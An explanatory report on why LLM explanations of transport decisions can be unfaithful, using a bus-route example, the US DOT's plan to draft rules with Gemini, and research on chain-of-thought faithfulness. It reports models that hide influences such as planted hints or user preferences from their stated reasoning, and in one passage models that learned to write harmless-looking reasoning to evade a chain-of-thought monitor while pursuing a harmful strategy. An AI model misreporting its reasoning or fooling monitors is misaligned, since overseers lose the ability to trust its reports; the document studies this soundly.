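# Why language models' explanations of transport decisions can mislead, and how explainability and retrieval methods address it

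## What an explanation of a transport decision claims

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model trained to predict text. It can also answer questions, choose between options and write explanations. Transport researchers and agencies now use LLMs for work that planners used to do with statistical models, simulations and their own judgement. *Generative AI in Transportation Planning* (Da, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys these uses, which include forecasting demand, controlling traffic signals, finding underused bus routes and summarising infrastructure plans for the public.

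LLMs are appealing partly because they can give reasons in ordinary language. A planner who asks why a model favours a new bus lane gets a paragraph instead of a table of coefficients. A rationale is the reason a model states for a decision, whether before or after making it. Da and colleagues count transparency among the potential benefits of generative AI for planning, but warn that "LLMs can generate plausible but misleading explanations". To judge whether an explanation misleads, a reader first has to identify its claims, and even a short explanation contains several.

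### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose a transit agency has to save money on weekends. It gives an LLM assistant a table of each bus route's Sunday boardings and operating costs, the agency's written service standards, and a manager's short note describing the problem. The assistant recommends cutting Sunday service on Route 12 "because few people ride it".

Part of that sentence is a claim that ridership is low, which is vague because eleven boardings a trip may be few for a downtown route but respectable for one on the edge of town. The word "because" adds a claim about the assistant, that low ridership produced its recommendation. The sentence also assumes that low ridership is reason enough to withdraw a bus. Testing the assistant cannot settle this value judgement, since a board member could accept every fact and still keep the service for riders who have no other way to get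 to work.

Leaving the value judgement to the board, a reader can ask four things about the sentence. It is plausible if it convinces a human reader. It is correct if it is true of the world, so that few people do in fact ride Route 12 on Sundays. It is grounded if a cited source or recorded data supports it. And it is faithful if it is accurate about what actually produced the decision. Each of these can hold while the other three fail, with no change to the wording:

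- The Sunday buses are full, no record suggests otherwise, and the assistant picked Route 12 because it stood first in the table. A board member who has never taken the bus finds the sentence perfectly believable. It is plausible and nothing else.
- Few people do ride Route 12, but the table has no boardings for it, and the assistant again went by row order. The board member passes a crowded stop every Sunday, unaware that the crowd is waiting for a different bus, and does not believe a word. The sentence is only correct.
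- A faulty passenger counter logged four boardings a trip on buses that carried forty, and the assistant cites the log. Row order made the choice, and the board member has seen the full buses. The sentence is only grounded.
- The assistant mistook Route 21's boardings for Route 12's and recommended the cut on the strength of that number. Low ridership really was its reason. But the buses are full, the records show it, and the board member knows it, so the sentence is only faithful.

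These cases are artificial, and in most of them somebody with the ridership log would catch the problem quickly. An unfaithful rationale is harder to catch when it is also plausible, correct and grounded. Suppose the manager's note mentions that the board has wanted to drop Route 12 for years, and the assistant follows that hint but cites low ridership as its reason. Ridership is in fact low, so a fact-checker who compares the explanation with the log finds nothing wrong.

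A counterfactual test could expose the hint. The test changes one thing, such as an input or a stated reason, and checks whether the decision changes. The agency could raise Route 12's boardings in the table to match its busiest route, leave the note alone, and ask again. If the assistant still recommends the cut, low ridership was not necessary for that recommendation. The agency could then restore the boardings and delete the note to see whether the recommendation depended on the hint.

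A stated reason can be true, documented and good without being what led the assistant to its decision. This matters little for a single decision that a planner rechecks from the log, because the planner can adopt the reason without relying on the assistant. It matters much more when the agency uses the rationale to predict what the assistant will do elsewhere. An agency that believes the assistant cuts routes for low ridership will expect it to spare busy ones, and may run it over sixty routes without checking each. If the assistant in fact follows hints from managers, that expectation is wrong, and the agency will learn of the error from its riders.

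### Where the terms come from

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from general research on explaining language models. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) call an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding". They use Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) definition of faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation represents the model's reasoning. They also note that a convincing explanation may be factually wrong or lack support in the input, so it helps to ask separately whether an explanation is plausible, correct and grounded.

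Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish. A planner can count passengers and open a cited document, but nobody has a record of the model's true reasons to compare with the stated ones. LLMs have billions of internal parameters, which their owners often keep private. Agarwal and colleagues found no agreed measure of faithfulness. Researchers mostly assess it from outside the model, by changing the input or the explanation and checking how the answer responds.

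The same paper sorts LLMs' explanations of themselves into several forms, two of which are easy to over-trust. One is the chain of thought, step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer or action. For Route 12, it might list the boardings, divide cost by riders, rank the routes and make a recommendation. These steps may not record how the model reached its decision, even though they come first. Researchers have found models rewriting such steps to fit an answer that had changed for an unrelated reason.

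A counterfactual explanation is a further claim, generated by the model, about what would have changed its answer, for instance that it would have kept Route 12 at thirty boardings a trip. It is easy to confuse with a counterfactual test, which means changing the figure in the table to thirty and running the model again.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that how faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its use. In their high-stakes example, a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation from a diagnostic system without checking it may choose the wrong treatment. Transport uses also vary in how much faithfulness they need. A chatbot that explains a timetable change to a passenger mainly has to describe the change correctly, while engineers who use a car's stated reasons to predict how it will behave near cyclists need those to be the actual reasons for its decisions.

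### What made the decision

So far, the assistant explaining the recommendation has also made it. In many transport systems, another component makes the decision and the LLM only writes the explanation. A reader who does not know this can run a sound test on the wrong component.

| Arrangement | What the rationale has to match | A first check |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM makes the decision | Whatever in the LLM's input and processing produced the choice | Change the input or the stated reason and ask again |
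| The LLM describes a decision by another model or an optimiser | The other program's goal, limits and calculation | Compare the text with that program's records, then rerun the program with one thing changed |
| The LLM answers from documents | The passages it cites | Open them, and see whether they support the answer and are still in force |

The first row covers both the Route 12 assistant and a driving vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and produces text about the scene and a trajectory, the series of future positions it plans for the car. The driving model's rationale might be that the car is slowing for a cyclist, and the question is whether the cyclist affected the trajectory.

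For the second row, suppose that a scheduling program searches for the cheapest Sunday timetable that the agency's buses and drivers can run. It drops Route 12, and an LLM receives the new timetable and writes that few people ride the route. That may be true, but the program may have dropped Route 12 because no driver's shift could cover it together with another route, without considering ridership at all. Rewording the LLM's instructions would change the explanation but not the timetable. A more informative test would be to give the scheduling program one more driver and see whether Route 12 comes back. This arrangement has an advantage over the first because an optimiser's goal and limits are written down, so an engineer can read them. A dispatch system built on Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible sequences of actions and picks the action that does best,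 shares this advantage. It can also log its simulations for use in an explanation.

The third row describes a resident who asks a chatbot why the agency cut the Sunday bus. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a document collection and gives them to the model before it answers. If the chatbot cites a board memo, the first check is whether the memo exists and supports the answer. Testing the chatbot cannot show whether the memo gives the board's real motives.

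Real products mix these. One assistant might look up the service standards, call the scheduling program and then choose among the timetables it returns. It is then worth finding out which step determined the outcome for Route 12 before testing anything.

### A federal department's plan to draft rules with an LLM

Explanations carry legal weight when a government agency issues them, and one transport agency has moved quickly to have an LLM write them. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with its own version of Gemini, Google's LLM. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, and writing one can take months or years. "We want good enough," said Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, according to meeting notes. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft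 in 30 days, ready for the federal office that reviews regulations. He told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

Staff members recalled that, at a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that most of what goes into their preambles is "word salad". The preamble is where an agency gives its reasons for a rule. When the presenter gave Gemini a topic from the audience, it produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking but seemed to give reasons for a regulation without including its text.

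The presenter showed little concern about hallucinations (false or invented statements that an LLM presents as fact) because staff would check the drafts. Proofreading can catch an incorrect or ungrounded preamble, but it is a poor way to find out whether the reasons given are the ones that led the department to the rule, particularly if Gemini also proposed the rule's content. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer of the department, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Other experts told ProPublica that an LLM could save time as a closely supervised research assistant. According to a staff member, the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished at the time.

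Since then officials have talked more about using AI to read documents than to write them. In July 2026 Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury said that AI was making the department's rulemaking "faster, more effective". Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026) quotes the example of digesting tens of thousands of public comments. Bradbury also expected AI to help review grant applications. The department's AI use plans describe software agents that sort comments and detect their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an excerpt from a Bloomberg story. Neither Bradbury's reported remarks nor the department's later AI policy mentions the aviation rule, and it is unclear what became of that rule.

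That policy, dated August 26, 2026, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results that go into a "final DOT action document" (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). That term presumably covers published rules, though the policy's list of definitions omits it. The text still gives the effective date as "JULY XX, 2026", so the policy may not be in force. The safeguard also depends on having enough qualified employees. By January, the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since President Trump returned to office, according to federal data cited by ProPublica.

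The provision on data retention matters more for faithfulness. The department will automatically destroy prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must first archive any that count as official records. Testing an explanation by repeating the decision with one input changed requires the original prompt. If nobody classed that prompt as a record, the test becomes impossible after a week, well before a court would hear a challenge to the rule.

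The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, requires reasoned decision-making, and courts ask agencies for their reasons. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher, a lawyer at the organisation Governing for Impact, points out that an agency relying on a computer model must already explain the model's assumptions and methodology. Ascher concedes that this duty may not reach every use of AI, and urges the public to ask agencies for their prompts, the outputs and an account of what staff did with them.

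An agency also cannot easily disown a rationale it has adopted. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, describes a federal ruling from May 2026 about humanities grants. Staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and used its answers to cancel more than 1,400 of them. One of ChatGPT's rationales was just the tag "#DEI". The government argued that the exchange had merely provided context, but the court held that ChatGPT's classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The case was decided on free speech and equal protection grounds, and different laws apply to a city bus operator, but an agency that pastes the assistant's sentence about Route 12 into a public notice should probably expect to defend it as its own.

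### The remedies that planners have on offer

Da and colleagues list "hallucinated or unrealistic outputs" among the problems that general-purpose models have with transport work, along with biased data and high computing costs. Their survey treats explainability and hallucination under a single heading, but an explanation can mislead without containing a hallucination. An assistant hallucinates if it invents a ridership figure, but its explanation also misleads if it cites the correct figure when it actually acted on the manager's note.

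The survey proposes explainable AI techniques, causal reasoning and RAG to make AI-assisted planning easier to interpret. It highlights one explainable AI technique, feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. The usual tool is SHAP, a method for computing Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. If a forecasting model predicts low Sunday ridership on Route 12, SHAP might attribute most of the shortfall to last year's boardings and a little to the weather. This can help assess whether an explanation is faithful to the forecasting model, but it doesn't show what would happen if the agency changed something.

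Causal reasoning addresses that second matter. Sunday ridership on Route 12 may be low because the bus comes only every two hours. If so, low ridership is a poor sign of what residents want. A confounder, which influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, may also create a misleading association between them. For instance, where most households own cars, fewer people take the bus and fewer press the agency to run it often, so sparse service and low ridership would occur together even if neither caused the other.

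RAG helps with grounding because it can give the model the actual boardings and service standard. Da and colleagues also suggest attaching confidence scores to the retrieved information, and asking a model the same question several times with small changes to see whether its answers agree. Agreement is a reasonable sign of stability, but an assistant that always follows the manager's note will also give consistent answers.

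The survey's suggestion that chain of thought makes AI outputs more interpretable needs the most care. Sequential, readable steps make an output easier for officials to follow and give a reviewer more statements to check against the data. They directly improve the explanation's plausibility, but a chain of thought that goes from boardings to costs to Route 12 still needs the same counterfactual test as a shorter rationale such as "because few people ride it".

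## Why a language model can give a reason it did not act on

Like transport planners, many researchers treat a chain of thought as a way to see how a model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret a model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 out of 27 did. Barez and colleagues consider this a mistake because the text often omits what drove the answer, though they would still use it to communicate with people. These omissions can arise in several ways, none of which requires an intent to deceive.

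### The rationale is more generated text

An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. When a planner asks the Route 12 assistant why it recommended the cut, it predicts words again, with the question and its own recommendation added to the input. It has no record of the calculation that produced the recommendation. It produces text that fits the question, and the text it learned from presumably includes many explanations from agencies that cut a bus route because few people rode it.

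Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues traced which internal features of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its answer to 36 + 59. Some features worked like a lookup table, for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others calculated. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. This explanation is plausible, because schools teach addition this way and the method does give 95, but it leaves out the lookup table.

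Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, conclude that real introspection is unlikely, because the process that generates the explanation has no special information about the process that generated the answer. That seems right as a default, although some evidence suggests that models have a small advantage in explaining themselves. They also point out that asking for an explanation can change the answer. If an agency tests its assistant with "explain your choice" in the instructions and later drops those words to save money, the system it tested is slightly different from the one it uses.

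Even with full access to its own workings, a model could not easily describe them in a paragraph. LLMs process many things in parallel, and several internal computations can lead to the same answer, while a written argument follows one line of reasoning. Much of the evidence for this comes from small models, so the details may not apply to large ones.

The counterfactual test is also harder to interpret when either of two reasons would have been enough. Suppose low ridership or the manager's note alone would have led the assistant to choose Route 12. The recommendation then stays the same if the agency raises the boardings figure but keeps the note, or deletes the note but restores the original low figure. A tester who changes one thing at a time could conclude that neither mattered, and would have to change both together to find out otherwise.

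Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, measured the mismatch between answers and explanations for two small Llama models, using more than 85,000 multiple-choice answers and about five explanations of each. They ranked the words of each question by their estimated contribution to the answer, then by their estimated contribution to the explanation, and compared the two rankings. A score of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The averages ran from 0.11 to 0.22 with one estimation method and from 0.39 to 0.46 with another, so the explanations drew only loosely on the words that had influenced the answers. Because the methods gave different results, both sets of averages call for caution. Training the models for a better match raised the scores, but the gains under one method did not carry over to the other.

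### Settling on an answer first

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a chain of thought produces the answer that follows it. They had a model with 175 billion parameters answer questions from eight multiple-choice tests, truncated each chain of thought after each sentence in turn, and asked for an answer at each point. If the answer stops changing early, the remaining steps are post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote them after the conclusion was settled. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

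They also planted errors in the written steps, and in one problem the model's answer depended on those steps. In that problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The planted error changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from the false figure, calculated 6%, found no such option and picked 4.67%.

The difference probably depends on how hard the problem is, because a model that cannot solve a problem in one go has to work it out in writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two later studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites research by Boppana and colleagues (2026) on "performative" reasoning, which continues long after the model has settled on its answer. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on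 most of their tasks, perhaps because they needed it less. Picking the quietest route from a sixty-row table is easy for a current LLM, so a chain of thought about Route 12 could well be performative. The model would depend more on its written steps if it had to coordinate driver shifts and transfer times across a whole network.

Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. The assistant might settle on Route 12 immediately because of its low ridership and then give that as its reason. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers mostly stayed the same with and without reasoning when the model already strongly favoured one of them, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more likely when its initial preference was weak. A truncation test can therefore show that the reasoning was unnecessary, but a different test is needed to show that it is wrong about the cause.

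*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, which uses 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" The same answer cannot be right for both questions in a pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly from the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example printed in the paper, it ignored the hemispheres and argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument is passable alone, but together they suggest that something other than geography was influencing the answer.

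Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 0.04% when it reasoned at length before answering. These models are old, but the low rates for the two reasoning models are encouraging. The researchers found signs of the bias inside the models before any reasoning began, but have not established the direction of causality. Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and those facts may change its answer.

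A transit agency could use this method with little effort. It could ask the assistant whether to cut Route 12 rather than Route 21, then ask again with the routes swapped, and check whether the assistant's standards change.

### What training rewards

Developers train LLMs partly on ratings of their answers. A rater can tell whether a stated reason is clear and sensible, but usually cannot tell whether that reason led to the answer. This training therefore rewards plausible reasons, and rewards faithful ones only when they are also plausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues say LLMs' explanations are persuasive partly because training pushes models to be coherent and helpful, and partly because of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the people they are talking to. They cite studies in which people often found explanations of wrong answers persuasive.

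Grading a model's reasoning during training can make that reasoning more misleading. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the training reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out a harmful strategy.

Models also learn from examples that may themselves be rationalisations. Vision-language-action models for driving learn to explain their decisions from sample rationales, which a larger "teacher" model writes for recorded drives. Developers commonly give the teacher the recorded trajectory, which shows what the car went on to do. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, argue that the teacher then works backwards from the outcome to a reason that fits it. They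 call this trajectory anchoring bias.

They tested it on 100 scenes in which the car braked hard, stopped or turned sharply. One teacher model wrote two rationales for each scene from the same camera images, vehicle data and instructions. The only difference was that one prompt also contained the car's next ten recorded positions, covering five seconds. Neither prompt asked the teacher to justify a known action. Two annotators scored all 200 rationales without knowing which prompt had produced them, then compared the two for each scene.

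| | Recorded path hidden | Recorded path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales with a severe hallucination | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Preferred in side-by-side judgements | 60.5% | 24.0% |

The remaining 15.5% of judgements were ties. A severe hallucination meant an invented object, event, traffic control or interaction that mattered to the decision. In one example, the teacher had been given the path, and its rationale included a mandatory-turn sign that was not in the scene. The sign presumably appeared there because it would explain the turn.

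Huang and colleagues call their overall score "causal faithfulness", but it measures how well a rationale fits the visible scene, which is closer to correctness or grounding. They also compared training examples rather than driving models trained on them, so the study does not show how much of the habit a model picks up. But a model that learns from such text is learning to match reasons to manoeuvres. Hiding the path did not solve the problem either, since the rate of invented evidence was still 29%.

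Their remedy is to make the model decide what to do from the scene before it sees any candidate trajectories. When one small model had to pick the right trajectory out of six, this raised its accuracy from 28.1% to 56.6% with no extra training. An agency could run into the same bias if it asked an LLM to write reasons for past service cuts and trained its planning assistant on the results. The LLM would be given the cuts first and would generate reasons to fit them.

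### Words and steering from different components

Huang and colleagues note that driving models typically join a large vision-language model, which handles the reasoning, to a much smaller "action expert" that specialises in geometry. The two exchange information, but nothing guarantees that the action expert relies on what the text mentions, so a driving model can describe one manoeuvre and plan another. Engineers can edit the stated reason to test whether the trajectory follows it.

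Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a car's vision system detects a cyclist but misclassifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust the text would look for a detection failure instead of the classification error.

### Influences that go unmentioned

In the best-known experiments, researchers plant an influence in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the answer in that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the position. They gave reasons for whichever answer the model had chosen, even when it was wrong.

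Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a more obvious influence by inserting a suggested answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, the hint for a trigonometry problem was "the answer is 4", and the model wrote a derivation that used invented arithmetic to reach 4. Models trained to reason at length seem to mention hints more often than other models. In a separate test by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

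An experiment by Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), reported in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, is much closer to the case of the Route 12 assistant and its manager's note. It tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Each question came with a cue about what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling refugees, the cue indicated a political preference. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool, such as an email search. It was either a plain summary of the preference ("explicit") or the raw emails, notes or browsing history from which a reader could infer it ("implicit").

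When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models mentioned this less often when the preference came from a tool result than when it came from a user message, and less often when it was implicit than when it was explicit. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

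Some of the matching answers may be coincidence, because each question had only two sides. Gema and colleagues limited this by keeping only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the cue. The absolute rates also depended on which LLM judged the transcripts, but the main pattern did not. That pattern is worrying for a transit agency because an assistant is less likely to record in its reasoning that it went along with a manager's note if it looks up the note in a shared folder than if the manager gives it the note in the chat.

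Experiments with planted cues don't show how often this happens with ordinary requests. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that samples a model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, looks for odd behaviour, and then edits the prompt to find the cause. A complete investigation costs one or two dollars. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 attempts.

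Tools for reading a model's internal activity can't yet replace changing the input and running the model again to find what caused a decision. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate this activity into words or labelled features. They gave the tools to another LLM, which had to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never whether one led to the other. The same kinds of tool have, however, helped to uncover quirks that researchers deliberately trained into models.

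### The case that explanations are informative

These experiments mostly look for failures, and an explanation could fail some of them while still containing a good deal of truth. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next, which is a form of simulatability. They argue that planted-hint tests will become less informative as models improve, because better models are misled by fewer hints. Their measure doesn't depend on misleading the model.

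It works as follows. A model receives a case, such as a patient's details, and gives an answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer, and has to guess how the first model will answer a similar case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

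If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of its 30 errors per hundred guesses, which gives a score of one third. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering health, business and ethics. Both cases in each pair came from real data and differed in at most two features. For every model, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and reduced their errors by a net 11.0% to 36.5%. This is solid evidence that self-explanations carry some information about a model's behaviour.

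The predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The original explanations still did better, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 3) and 4.3 points (GPT-5) of normalised gain. The researchers take this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which is a fair reading, but the substitutes did nearly as well. For the GPT-5 models, their own explanations removed 35.9% of errors and those from other families removed 31.7%. Most of the benefit seems to come from a reasonable general account of such cases, and only a small part from knowledge only the model could have.

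An explanation can also improve people's predictions while leaving out something important. Suppose the transit agency's assistant decides most of its sixty routes on ridership but follows the manager's note on six. Without an explanation, an observer predicts 40 of the 60 recommendations correctly. After reading "because few people ride it", the observer gets 54 right. That removes 14 of the 20 errors, a normalised gain of 70%, which is about twice the best result in the study. The six remaining errors are all on routes where the assistant followed the manager's note, which the explanation doesn't mention.

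The measure could fail to detect the note's influence if every test case included the same note. Mayne and colleagues varied features in the datasets, such as age or occupation, so an influence that stayed the same in both cases would not have lowered the score.

Mayne and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. One came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose between continuing straight ahead, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It continued, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Of the seven datasets, these moral dilemmas are the closest to a transport decision, and explanations helped least on them, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset.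 The researchers acknowledge that an average of this kind may not be enough for safety-critical uses.

### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests, most of which edit the input and observe the output, don't suit LLMs that explain their own answers. An LLM can give different answers to an identical prompt, so a change after an edit may be due to chance. Trivial details such as a comma may also affect the answer, so an edit can have an effect for a reason the tester didn't intend. Deleting information may not remove its influence, because the model can still use what it learned in training, and an unnatural edited prompt can itself cause odd behaviour.

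Some experiments already address parts of this problem. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses per prompt, counted an edit as effective only if it shifted the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and excluded cases where minor rewording changed the output for no apparent reason. Mayne and colleagues used real records to avoid unnatural prompts, and estimated how much randomness limits the score. For one Qwen model, a predictor that always chose the most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%, so chance accounts for only part of the shortfall.

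The objection about chance is still partly right. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more responses from eight of their models, an average of 24% of the pairs they had flagged as unfaithful were no longer flagged. An agency that runs the Route 12 test once with the real boardings and once with the raised ones learns very little. It would do better to run each version a few dozen times and to add a version with an irrelevant change, such as a reworded column heading. If the new heading changes the recommendation as often as the new boardings do, the test provides little evidence that the model relied on ridership.

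Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether an explanation helps people act. They still consider faithfulness necessary, since in their view "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". But they suggest treating an LLM's reasons as arguments for a person to weigh. The assistant could set out the case for and against keeping the Sunday bus, and the board could check each point before deciding. People have no time to weigh arguments in a moving car, so an engineer has to check whether the car's stated reasons match its trajectory.

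## Checking explanations of travel forecasts, signal timing and policy choices

Before the transit agency cuts Sunday service on Route 12, it will want to know how riders would travel instead. Since the 1970s, researchers have mostly forecast such choices with discrete choice models, which use survey data to estimate how much weight people give to the time, cost and other features of each option. Anyone with some training can interpret those weights. Researchers have now tried forecasting with LLMs, partly because an LLM can generate an explanation for each prediction.

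### Predicted trips with reasons attached

In *Enhancing Travel Choice Modeling with Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tian and colleagues (2024) used the language model Llama 3 to predict whether people in a London travel survey walked, cycled, drove or took public transport. It was right 77.2% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the best conventional model. They also claim to provide "explicit explanations for individual predictions", but support this with a single example. In that example, the model predicted that a traveller would drive, and its rationale listed four reasons: two vehicles were available, driving took 0.17 hours against 0.76 on foot, it cost £0.47 against £1.50 by public transport, and the traveller had driven in similar conditions before.

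A reader can check whether the rationale is grounded by comparing those figures with the survey record. Zhai and colleagues don't report changing any of the figures to see whether the prediction changed. In the prompt printed with the example, they ask only for the predicted mode, so the rationale probably came from a separate request.

The accuracy results offer indirect evidence about one of the four reasons. Accuracy fell to 57.6% without any past trips in the prompt, so past trips clearly influenced the predictions. But trips by similar travellers helped almost as much as the traveller's own (76.8% accuracy against 77.2%), so the model may not have relied much on that person's particular habits.

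Alsaleh and Farooq (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Towards Locally Deployable Fine-Tuned Causal Large Language Models for Mode Choice Behaviour*, collecting 79,200 predictions from eleven fairly small models on three travel surveys. For one of these, a Swiss survey, they scored the models' reasons with an "Explanation Strength Index", the share of five words (time, cost, comfort, convenience and frequency) that appear in the text. "The train saves time and cost" and "time and cost made no difference" both score 0.4. The index measures what an explanation mentions and gives little evidence of what influenced the prediction.

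The index is also a poor guide to accuracy. When the models were given example trips, they mentioned fewer factors but predicted better. The index averaged 0.55 to 0.60 without examples and 0.40 to 0.43 with them, while the best model's weighted F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.542 to 0.619.

In a more informative comparison, the same study asked for reasoning before the choice in half of its prompts and for only the choice in the other half. This difference accounted for at most 1.1% of the explained variation in accuracy on any of the surveys. The written reasoning therefore seems to have done little to improve the predictions, much as Lanham and colleagues found on easy school questions. Similar average accuracy could still hide changes to individual predictions.

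Alsaleh and Farooq then trained one of the models further on the Swiss survey. It reached an F1 score of 0.6845, slightly better than the discrete choice models and neural network they compared it with, and they present it as combining prediction with interpretability. But each training example gave the traveller, the trip and the chosen mode, with no reason for the choice, so the training rewarded correct predictions regardless of how the model might explain them.

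They also describe an earlier experiment by Mo and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-3.5 predicted commuters' choices about as accurately as conventional models, but its explanations contained occasional logical violations and hallucinations. A logical violation would be, for instance, explaining a preference for the train by its lower fare when the prompt lists the train's fare as higher. A careful reader can catch such errors by comparing the explanation with the prompt, without running the model again.

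*AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) includes an explanation that contradicts the travel times the model was given. The study simulated sixteen commuters who chose between two routes every day for 100 days, with each route slowing down as more of them used it. An LLM played each commuter. It received a personality profile and a record of past travel times, and had to state its reason before choosing. In one case, a small Llama model chose route 1 and gave as its reason that the route had "a slightly lower" average travel time, but the commuter's record showed 24.14 minutes for route 1 and 23.86 for route 2.

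That reason is incorrect, but it could still be faithful if the model misread the figures, like the assistant that mistook Route 21's boardings for Route 12's. Rerunning the choice with route 2 clearly faster would help show whether the reason was faithful. If the model still took route 1, its choice may have depended more on habit, since it had taken that route 52 times and route 2 only 16 times.

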